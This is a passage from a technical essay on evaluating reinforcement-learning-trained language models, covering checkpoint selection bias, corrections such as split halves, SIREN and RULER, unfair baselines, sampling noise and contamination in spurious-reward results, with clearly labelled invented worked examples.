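Checkpoint selection is one of many choices that can fit a model to a benchmark. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for turning base models into assistants, divides its evaluations into a development suite and an unseen suite. The team used development scores to choose data mixtures, algorithms and hyperparameters, and didn't look at unseen scores until it had finished. Both suites cover the same skills, except that the unseen suite has no safety test. If a model improves much more on the development suite than on the unseen one, the team may have overfitted its choices to particular benchmarks.

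*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same approach for the base models of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. It reports that the held-out tasks were not run before release and that gains on the development tasks largely carried over to them. It recommends that all developers keep some evaluations unseen and state which ones.

An unseen benchmark suite protects against bias from more of the researchers' choices than a separate validation set does. In CriticOPD, the validation set kept the six benchmarks out of checkpoint selection, but the researchers could still see the benchmark scores while designing the method. An unseen suite would have let them test the finished method on benchmarks that had influenced none of their decisions.

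An unseen suite doesn't guarantee a fair comparison with other developers' models. The OLMo 2 team points out that competitors may have used its unseen tasks during development. Selection bias would then inflate the competitors' scores but not OLMo 2's, and the comparison would understate how well OLMo 2 does. The suite also becomes less useful after the first results, because the team will know those scores when it designs its next model.

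## Reporting the score and correcting for selection

A clean validation set protects the reported scores only if the researcher makes every choice before seeing those scores. The safest order is to choose the checkpoint, freeze it, run the reported suite once and publish the result.

The researcher should freeze the evaluation setup as well as the weights. The prompt, answer checker, token limit, sampling settings and number of answers per problem can each change a score by as much as the choice of checkpoint does, so the researcher should write them down before the first test. This record should include the list of benchmarks, because dropping one after a poor result is also selection. If the answer checker has a bug, the researcher should fix it, rescore every model and mention the change.

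The last checkpoint should go through the same evaluation, so that readers can see how much selection improved the score. But the researcher can't use a higher test score as a reason to switch to the last checkpoint. Reporting the higher score of two equally good checkpoints would inflate a MATH-500 result by about 0.45 percentage points on average, if both have an accuracy of 80% and their results have a correlation of 0.8.

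### What to publish

A paper should give:

- the selection rule, including the validation set and how the researcher broke ties,
- the number of candidates, counting every learning rate, seed and prompt compared,
- the scores of the selected and last checkpoints on each reported benchmark,
- an interval over problems and an interval over seeds, and
- any reported benchmark whose scores influenced a decision during development.

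The interval over problems shows how much the score might change on another set of similar problems. Averaging each problem's results over answers and seeds gives n values, one per problem, and the interval's half-width is their standard deviation divided by √n and multiplied by 1.96. The interval over seeds shows how much the score might change with a new training run. With three seeds, its half-width is the standard deviation of the three scores, divided by √3 and multiplied by 4.30. The multiplier is larger because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

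For an invented run, the disclosure could read:

> We trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 400 steps at each of two learning rates and saved a checkpoint every 20 steps, which gave 40 candidates. We kept the one with the highest avg@4 on 500 MATH problems that appear in neither our training data nor the reported benchmarks, taking the earlier one in a tie. This was step 320 at the lower learning rate, with a validation score of 83.0%. We chose it with one seed, then trained two more seeds and took step 320 from each. We fixed all test settings in advance and ran the reported suite once. On MATH-500 (avg@4), the three seeds scored 80.8%, 81.5% and 82.2% at step 320, an average of 81.5% (95% interval ±3.1 points over problems, ±1.7 over seeds). The last checkpoints averaged 81.1%, a difference of 0.4 points (−0.6 to 1.4). We looked at AMC 2023 scores while designing the reward, so we list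 them as validation scores and leave them out of the average.

A reader can use the number of candidates to estimate how much luck raised the validation score. The expected maximum for 40 candidates is 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. Under the earlier assumptions about repeated answers, the 83.0% is therefore about 1.1 pp too high. The MATH-500 score doesn't have this bias.

### When the benchmark has already guided the choice

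If the researcher has already picked the checkpoint by its MATH-500 score, the simplest remedy is to label that score a validation score and leave it out of the average for both the new model and the baselines. The average then covers one fewer benchmark, but this remedy requires no statistical assumptions.

If the researcher saved each candidate's result on every problem, the split-half method described earlier can still give a fair test score. Here is an invented example with 20 candidates, in which the two halves swap roles:

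| Problems used to choose | Chosen checkpoint | Score on those 250 | Score on the other 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A | Step 240 | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Half B | Step 300 | 83.2% | 81.2% |
| Average | | 83.0% | 80.8% |

The held-out halves average 80.8%, which is an unbiased estimate of the accuracy this selection rule achieves when it uses 250 problems to choose a checkpoint. Swapping the halves also cancels any difference in difficulty between them. If half A is one point easier for every checkpoint, the gap in the first row grows by a point and the gap in the second shrinks by a point.

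The same results can correct the score of the checkpoint that scored highest on all 500 problems. Say this was step 280, with 82.4%. The average gap between the two columns, 2.2 pp, estimates the bias from choosing on 250 problems. With twice as many problems, the bias among equally good checkpoints is √½ times as large, so the correction is 2.2 × 0.71 ≈ 1.6 pp, which gives a corrected score of 80.8%.

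The result from a single split depends heavily on which problems fall in which half. Averaging over a few hundred random splits, as Chang and colleagues did, removes that source of noise and requires no new answers from the model.

The factor √½ is too large when some checkpoints really are better than others. In the earlier case, where the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.6 pp, choosing on 250 problems gives a bias of 1.2 pp. The rule scales this down to 0.9 pp, but the actual bias on 500 problems is 0.7 pp.

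Splitting the benchmark can correct only for the choice among saved checkpoints. If the researcher changed the reward after seeing MATH-500 results and trained again, problems in both halves influenced the new checkpoints, so neither half is truly held out.

### A correction designed for prompt search

In May 2026, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, proposed a correction for tuners, programs that try many prompts for a language model and return the best. They first define what the reported number should estimate. A tuner with budget B works on a set D of development problems and returns a prompt â(B; D). Its true performance is

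θ(B) = E[ μ(W, â(B; D)) ],

where W is a new problem and μ(W, a) is the model's expected score on W with prompt a. The average covers new problems, different development sets and the tuner's own randomness. It therefore describes the whole procedure of tuning and then using the result, not one winning prompt.

Estimating θ(B) directly would mean running the tuner many times. The proposed method, SIREN, has a narrower target. It treats the search as finished, with a fixed shortlist of K prompts, and uses M evaluation problems that the tuner never saw. The steps are:

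1. Split the M problems at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
2. Calculate each prompt's accuracy Sₖ on the scoring half, and convert the accuracies into weights qₖ = exp(Sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ/τ). A smaller τ gives the leader more weight.
3. Calculate each prompt's accuracy Tₖ on the held-out half, and take the weighted average Σₖ qₖTₖ.
4. Repeat for ten splits and average the results.

The target is the average value of this calculation over repeated draws of the evaluation problems, with the shortlist and split design held fixed.

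The confidence interval allows for the two ways a problem can affect the estimate. In the held-out half it changes the accuracies, and in the scoring half it changes the weights. The combined effect of problem i is

ψᵢ = average over splits of [ Σₖ qₖuᵢₖ + Σₖ Tₖ Σⱼ (∂qₖ/∂Sⱼ) vᵢⱼ ].

Here uᵢₖ is the difference between prompt k's result on problem i and the prompt's held-out average, multiplied by M and divided by the size of the held-out half. It is zero if problem i is not in that half. The term vᵢⱼ is the same quantity for the scoring half. SIREN then subtracts the mean effect from each problem's effect, multiplies each difference by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and adds up the products. It repeats this 2,000 times and uses the spread of the sums to compute the interval, without rerunning the tuner.

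The proof assumes that the evaluation problems are independent draws from one source, that the shortlist is fixed, and that the weights change smoothly with the scores. Picking the top-scoring prompt violates the last assumption, because a tiny change in score can change which prompt is picked. The theory covers that rule only with smoothing or a clear margin between the candidates.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN in simulations with 500 problems and equally good candidates. The table compares SIREN's bias with the bias from reporting the top score. It also shows the prediction from the formula for equally good candidates, using the correlation of 0.23 implied by the simulated problem difficulties.

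| Candidates | Bias of the top score | Predicted by the formula | Bias of SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 pp | 1.6 pp | −0.2 pp |
| 5 | 2.3 pp | 2.2 pp | 0.0 pp |
| 10 | 3.1 pp | 3.0 pp | 0.1 pp |
| 20 | 3.7 pp | 3.6 pp | 0.1 pp |
| 50 | 4.0 pp | 4.3 pp | −0.3 pp |

When one system had 50 candidates and an equally good rival had three, comparing top scores favoured the first system 94% of the time.

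In simulations with 100 to 2,000 problems, SIREN's 95% intervals contained the target 93.9% to 95.9% of the time. Picking the single best candidate in each split instead of using weights reduced this coverage to as low as 89.8%. Coverage was lowest when the candidates were moderately close, where the best one often changed from split to split and a wrong choice still reduced accuracy somewhat.

The results on real prompts are harder to interpret because the main experiments use τ = 1, which makes the weights almost equal. If 19 candidates score 80% and one scores 82%, the leader gets 5.1% of the weight, when an equal share would be 5.0%. SIREN then estimates something very close to the average accuracy of the shortlist.

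In tests with 11 language models on mathematics and law questions, the top prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above SIREN's reference value. Part of that gap exists because the best prompt is better than the average one. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average error was 0.22 points for the top score and 0.24 points for SIREN. Selection bias was therefore probably small in these tests, which used shortlists of six or ten prompts and more than 1,100 problems.

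The repeated splits apply directly to checkpoints, because the saved checkpoints of a finished run are a fixed shortlist. MATH-500 can serve as the evaluation set if its scores influenced nothing before the choice of checkpoint. Weighting the checkpoints is less suitable, because a researcher normally keeps only one. Setting τ to 0.005 would give the leader in the example about three quarters of the weight, but a chance difference of one point would then shift much of the weight, and the approximation behind the interval would become unreliable. For a single checkpoint, the split-half method estimates the right quantity, though its interval may be too narrow when the top checkpoints have similar scores. Neither method's interval includes differences between training seeds.

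### A correction designed for leaderboards

In a November 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues correct the score at every position on a leaderboard. They define the bias at position k as the average amount by which the k-th ranked model's score exceeds its true accuracy, which at the first position is the winner's curse.

Their method, RULER, needs a table with one row per problem and one column per model. It draws m rows at random with replacement, where m is N^0.9 for a benchmark of N problems, or 268 for N = 500. It ranks the models on those rows and records how much the top model's score on them exceeds its score on all N problems. It repeats this 5,000 times, averages the excess, and multiplies the average by √(m/N) to adjust for the smaller sample. If the average excess on MATH-500 were 1.6 pp, the correction would be 1.6 × 0.73, or 1.2 pp.

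Drawing fewer than N rows makes the correction larger. This helps when checkpoints are equally good, because the resampling treats their observed scores as true accuracies. Noise has already spread those scores out, so the checkpoints look unequal and the resampling underestimates the effect of luck. Under the normal model used earlier, drawing m rows removes a share of 1/√(1 + m/N) of the bias when the checkpoints are equally good. With N = 500, that is 71% for m = 500, 81% for m = 268 and 98% for m = 22. For 20 equally good checkpoints with a bias of 1.5 pp, the default setting of m = 268 would therefore remove about 1.2 pp.

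When one candidate is clearly better, very small samples make the correction too large. Xu and colleagues simulated two models ten points apart on 500 problems, where the true bias is less than 0.01 pp. The correction was 0.18 pp with 268 rows and 0.82 pp with 41 rows.

The theory assumes that problems are drawn independently from one source and that the number of models is fixed. It also assumes that the models fall into tiers, with equal accuracy within a tier and clear gaps between tiers. Models' results on the same problem can be correlated in any way. Under these conditions, the remaining bias shrinks faster than 1/√N as the number of problems, N, grows.

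Xu and colleagues compared four corrections in a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The simulation had 173 models, 472 problems and known true accuracies. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error.

| Correction | Remaining bias of the winner's score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 pp | 1.97 pp |
| RULER | 0.21 pp | 1.55 pp |
| Resampling all 472 problems | 0.46 pp | 1.62 pp |
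| Shrinking scores towards a common distribution | 1.10 pp | 1.75 pp |
| Split halves | 0.06 pp | 1.64 pp |

Split halves removed the most bias, but the size of its correction varied more across simulated benchmarks (standard deviation 0.49 pp, compared with 0.29 pp for RULER). Even the best method reduced the typical error by only about a fifth. Most of the remaining error is sampling error from having 472 problems, which no correction for selection can remove.

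On the real SWE-bench Verified (500 problems), RULER lowered the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The researchers also ranked models on half of each of 14 benchmarks and checked the winner's score on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points.

RULER suits checkpoints better than SIREN because it corrects the score of a single winner. Its theory allows for the strong correlation between checkpoints, and late checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy come close to forming a tier. The table entries can be averages over several answers. RULER also gives the share of resamples in which each candidate ranks first. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three models ranked first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of resamples. Similar shares for three checkpoints would show that the choice between them was close to random.

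The correction applies on average to whichever checkpoint ranks first, so researchers shouldn't use corrected scores to choose a different checkpoint. A paper that uses RULER or split halves should print the raw score beside the corrected one and name the method. Xu and colleagues warn that contamination and submissions adapted to earlier scores can add bias that their method doesn't correct.

### Earlier remedies for repeated use

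Two methods from 2015 address the harder case in which each new candidate depends on earlier scores. Both limit what the test set reveals.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout. An analyst can study the training data freely but can consult the holdout data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. When the analyst asks about a quantity, such as a model's accuracy, the algorithm compares its values on the training and holdout data. If the values are close, it reports only that they are close. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout value with random noise added. The noise is based on differential privacy, which limits how much any single data point can influence the output.

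The number of questions asked of a holdout set can grow exponentially with its size, n, as long as the number that expose overfitting grows no faster than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a related method, notes this quadratic limit.

The Ladder, the leaderboard rule mentioned earlier, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by more than a fixed step η, and it rounds published scores to a multiple of η (Blum and Hardt, 2015, *The Ladder*). Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so participants cannot exploit small chance gains. Participants can use earlier results in any way, and the worst-case error grows only with the cube root of log(k)/n for k submissions and n test items. In a deliberate attack, the usual Kaggle leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's bias stayed small. On submissions to a real Kaggle competition, the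 two leaderboards did not differ significantly.

Neither method helps much with MATH-500. Both need someone to keep the answers hidden, but anyone can download MATH-500 and calculate exact scores. Thresholdout also needs training and holdout data from the same source, whereas RLVR problems often come from elsewhere. Even if a researcher split MATH-500 into two sets of 250, the difference between the two scores of a checkpoint with 80% accuracy would have a standard error of 3.6 pp. A threshold wide enough to allow for that would miss overfitting of 1 or 2 pp.

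The Ladder's guarantee is also very weak at this size. For 500 problems and 20 submissions, the inequality Blum and Hardt prove guarantees with 95% confidence only that the published best score is within about 39 points of the true value. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual error would normally be far smaller. But guaranteeing an error of at most 2 points would take about four million problems. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of problems needed grows roughly with the inverse cube of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. That number also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant uses.

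## Judging a claimed gain over a baseline

A claimed gain is the difference between a trained model's score and a baseline, usually the same model's score before training, so correcting only the trained model's score can still leave the gain wrong. If the baseline is five points too low, the gain is five points too high. The baseline is worth checking first because that may only require finding another team's score for the same model. Comparing the gain with the noise takes some arithmetic, and ruling out leakage may take new experiments.

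### Is the baseline fair?

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. It compared each paper's score for the untrained model with a reference score, taken either from the model's developer or from the standardized evaluation in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Most of the papers reported baselines well below the reference scores. In several, even the trained model scored below the reference score for the untrained one.

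Two of the seven papers show how much the baseline matters. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and, separately, with random ones. Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version on a single problem. The table shows their MATH-500 results beside the standardized baselines.

| Training | Paper's baseline | After training | Standardized baseline | Claimed gain | Gain over standardized baseline |
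|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, random rewards | about 49% | about 70% | 64.3% | 21.4 pp | about 6 pp |
| 7B, correct rewards | about 49% | about 78% | 64.3% | 29.1 pp | about 14 pp |
| 1.5B, one problem | 36.0% | 73.6% | 51.7% | 37.6 pp | 21.9 pp |

Prabhu worked on both the critique and the standardized evaluation, so the two are not independent. But two other teams, which developed the training methods Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, also measured about 64% for the untrained 7B model.

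Chandak and colleagues suggest that baselines may be low because the answer checker misses correct answers in an unexpected format, the token limit cuts solutions short, or the sampling settings don't suit the model. If training mainly teaches a model to cope with the test format, a better prompt could produce the same gain without changing any weights.

One reader objected that a better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score. If it added 15 points to both scores, the original gain would be correct. Chandak and colleagues replied that they knew of no released checkpoints on which to test this. The objection is sound, so the last column of the table is not a corrected gain. Calculating one would require testing both models under the same good settings.

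*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the random-reward experiments by the same team, reports that the original results hold across several prompts. But it also reports that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained 7B model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over its score with Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

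Removing the chat template has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model scored 72.2% without it, slightly more than the random-reward model's 70%. They conclude that much of this model's apparent gain from reinforcement learning comes from adapting to the template. Training with correct rewards still led to a score about six points above 72.2%, so it probably added something that changing the prompt could not.

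A fair comparison also gives both models the same number of attempts. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, warn against comparing a trained model's pass@k (at least one correct answer in k attempts) with a baseline's score from a single attempt. They recommend plotting both models' accuracy against k.

Tu and colleagues also rescored published models under matched settings, averaging over 32 answers per problem. Open-RS3, a small reasoning model, fell from a reported 46.7% on AIME 2024 to 30.9%. But one Nemotron model rose from 79.3% to 85.7% on AMC 2023, so inconsistent scoring can hide gains as well as create them.

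### Is the gain larger than the noise?

Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. In their later comparison, the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models had standard deviations of 3.3 to 7.7 points on AIME 2024. If two models' scores each have a standard deviation of five points, the difference between single evaluations of them has a standard deviation of seven, so a seven-point gain could easily be chance. Averaging ten evaluations of each model reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 2.2 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluations for small benchmarks.

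Sampling settings also affect scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens, moved them by up to 8. One model's AIME 2024 score also varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. Part of that range is sampling noise, which would produce a spread of about four points among five averages of ten runs. A baseline copied from another paper may therefore differ by several points just because another team ran it.

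Hochlehnert and colleagues then rescored published models with one set of tools, running each AIME ten times and MATH-500 three times. The table shows how many percentage points some of these models gained over their starting models. R1-Distill is a small model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on a larger model's reasoning.

| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
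|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | 1.0 | 2.4 | −0.7 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | 6.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill 1.5B | 7.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | 8.3 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.0 | −0.9 | 12.2 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.3 | 0.1 | 15.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4 | 15.7 | 19.3 |

The developers of Open-RS3 had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but almost none of that remained when Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated the model. Among the models built on R1-Distill, they found robust improvement only for DeepScaleR. Reinforcement learning produced clearer gains when it started from base models. Open Reasoner Zero outperformed Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions, but most of the other models trained this way did not.

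LIMR and Oat-Zero improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Leaked AIME 2024 problems or checkpoint selection on that contest could produce this pattern. The difficulty of AIME 2025 could also produce it, because a model that solves under 9% of a contest may need a large improvement to solve even one more problem. But Open Reasoner Zero gained almost equally on both contests from an even weaker start, so AIME 2025 was not too hard to show progress.

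Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning from stronger models held up better. OpenThinker, for example, gained about 18 points on both contests. But this method requires a stronger model to learn from, so it isn't better in every case.

### Does the gain appear where leakage is impossible?

A gain can pass both checks and still depend on problems the model saw before training. The random-reward result raised this suspicion, because random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. In an early version of their paper, Shao and colleagues also reported a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers. The same training often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

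These experiments used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. With random rewards, it is equally likely to reinforce good and bad answers, so the updates should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability.

An example from Wu and colleagues shows how clipping can favour what a model already does. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, and the effects of the two limits roughly balance. A token at 85% has limits of 68% and 102%, but a probability can't exceed 100%, so only the lower limit applies. Over many updates, this tends to make likely tokens more likely.

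Shao and colleagues argue that this process strengthens a useful habit of Qwen2.5-Math models, which is writing Python code as part of their reasoning without running it. The share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% with random or otherwise uninformative rewards. Wu and colleagues argue instead that the process strengthens recall of memorized answers, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) makes a similar argument. Qwen can complete MATH-500 problems from their opening words, which shows that leaked text was available to recall.

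Wu and colleagues tested their account on RandomCalculation, a set of newly generated arithmetic problems. A program builds expressions that take 1 to 20 steps to evaluate, using whole numbers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step or ten-step problems and kept 300 for validation.

The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never be positive. For an answer a and a correct value b, the correct reward was instead

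r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct value is 100 and the model answers 100.5, the reward is about 0.75.

With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and passed the best of 16 answers from the untrained model. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. Reversing the reward made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues attribute the small gains to the model learning the answer format and conclude that leaked data explains the large gains on MATH-500.

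The experiment shows that random rewards can't generally replace correct ones, but it doesn't fully separate the two accounts. A habit that helps with competition problems, such as setting out a solution as code, may not help with long decimal arithmetic. The clearest test would use new problems that resemble MATH-500 in style and difficulty. The gain should vanish on them if it comes from recalled answers, but not if it comes from a useful habit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of RLVR with faulty rewards, reports that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. However, those problems are much harder than most of MATH-500.

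Prompting gives some support to the habit account. "Spurious Rewards" reports that adding "Let's solve this using Python" to the prompt raised the untrained 7B model's MATH-500 score by 15.0 points. But code-style reasoning doesn't prove that the model worked out the answer. Wu and colleagues also found Python code in Qwen's answers to partial problems, and suggest that Qwen had seen the problems with worked solutions.

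*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for existing habits. It reports gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. The study compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when the model had begun training on more selective, task-focused data. Both learned from the same stored answers and random rewards, in 16 runs each. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With answers from the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points on average, respectively.

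In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. In the best of 32 runs, a still later checkpoint rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they also removed the instruction, the checkpoint never exceeded 23%. The random tokens contained no problem to recall, so the successful runs probably strengthened a general way of answering.

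The best runs overstate the gain to expect from random rewards. In the stored-answer experiment, one run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain in its group was 4.5 points.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of clipping to changes in how varied the model's output is. It argues that contamination did not affect its experiments because its training sets are not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but the model could still have seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* considers the cause of the gains unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

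Leaked answers and the model's existing habits may both contribute to a gain. Researchers can guard against both, without knowing how much each contributes, by training one model with random rewards as a control. If correct rewards add 29.1 points and random rewards add 21.4, only the 7.7-point difference can be credited to rewarding the right answers. Testing a second model family and a benchmark newer than the starting model would show whether that difference also depends on Qwen's earlier training.

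### Training on the test problems themselves

If a benchmark measures how well training carries over to unseen problems, a model trained on the test problems should have a large advantage. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another on its test problems, then evaluating both on the test problems. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning, averaged over ten evaluations. HeadQA contains questions from Spanish medical exams.

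| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training problems | Trained on test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80% | 74.04% | 74.00% |
| GSM8K | 88.40% | 91.72% | 91.87% |
| HeadQA | 52.24% | 75.20% | 75.60% |

Training on the test problems had almost no extra benefit. Chen and colleagues found similarly small differences with another algorithm and with Llama 3 8B, which scored 43.75% and 43.82% on MATH. The Llama result matters because Qwen may already have seen both sets of problems. Chen and colleagues argue that leakage can't be the explanation because the trained models improved over the starting model, but a model can improve whether or not it has seen the problems before.

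They conclude that success on an unseen test set is no longer enough to show that reinforcement learning generalizes. A simpler reading is that these short runs taught the model little about individual problems. Training on a tenth of the MATH training problems raised the score to 73.64%, which is nearly the whole gain. The model may have learned to present answers in the right form or to use its existing methods more reliably, and it could have learned that from either set of problems.

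Supervised fine-tuning gave very different results. The 7B model scored 64.2% on MATH after fine-tuning on the test problems and 42.0% after fine-tuning on training problems with worked reasoning. Both scores are below the 68.8% it achieved before fine-tuning, so this is a poor example of the method. Still, the gap suggests that fine-tuning stores particular answers more readily. The study therefore doesn't justify ignoring leaks in pretraining or fine-tuning data.

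A gain on MATH's test set may be weak evidence of improvement on other kinds of problems, even if no test problems leaked into the training data. Chen and colleagues also trained the 7B model on 2,000 closely related problems. Accuracy rose by 7.25 points on the most similar test problems but fell by 2.5 points on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so the drop amounts to two answers, but the gain clearly shrank as the test problems became less similar.

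### An invented results table, line by line

Suppose researchers train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a new reward, using only problems published before 2025. They save 30 checkpoints, keep the one with the highest MATH-500 score, and compare it with the last checkpoint of a standard RLVR run. Each method has one training run. The scores come from one answer per problem, except on AIME 2025, where they are averaged over 32 answers per problem.

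| Benchmark | Starting model | Standard RLVR | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50.2% | 77.4% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.5% | 9.4% | 10.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 29.1% | 39.3% | 43.5% |
| Average | 25.3% | 38.2% | 41.7% |

On MATH-500, the starting score is far below the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured. The 29.6-point gain shrinks to 15.5 points from their baseline, and to 7.6 points from the 72.2% that Wu and colleagues got without the chat template. The new reward leads standard RLVR by 2.4 points, but choosing among 30 checkpoints would add about 1.6 points under the assumptions used earlier, and the standard run had only one candidate. The remaining lead of 0.8 points is well within the standard error of about 1.8.

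The model trained with the new reward answers ten AIME 2024 problems correctly and the baseline answers eight, which would be weak evidence even without contamination. The starting model can also complete some of these problems from memory, so the result adds almost nothing to the case for the new reward.

AIME 2025 took place after the starting model's release, and the training problems are older than the contest, so its problems are unlikely to have leaked into training. The lead on it is only 0.7 points, and noise from sampling answers could produce a larger one. But accuracy is near 10%, so the contest is too hard to rule out a useful improvement. A few hundred new problems of moderate difficulty would be a better test.

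OlympiadBench provides the best evidence for the new reward. The starting model's score agrees with the 29.0% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured, and the researchers did not use the benchmark to choose the checkpoint. If benchmark problems leaked into the starting model's training data, they would probably help both methods. The lead of 4.2 points is just over twice its standard error of 1.9, if the difference between the two scores varies about as much as one score does. But if scores from repeated training runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error would rise to 2.8, and the lead would no longer be significant. The researchers should train both methods with more seeds.

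The average makes the new reward look better than these results justify. Almost half of its 3.5-point lead over standard RLVR comes from two AIME 2024 problems. Without that contest and MATH-500, the lead is about 2.5 points, nearly all of it from OlympiadBench. The average gain over the starting model also falls from 16.4 to 11.0 points if we use Hochlehnert and colleagues' four baselines instead of the paper's own. The table supports the claim that training improved the model's scores, but not yet that the new reward works better than the standard one.
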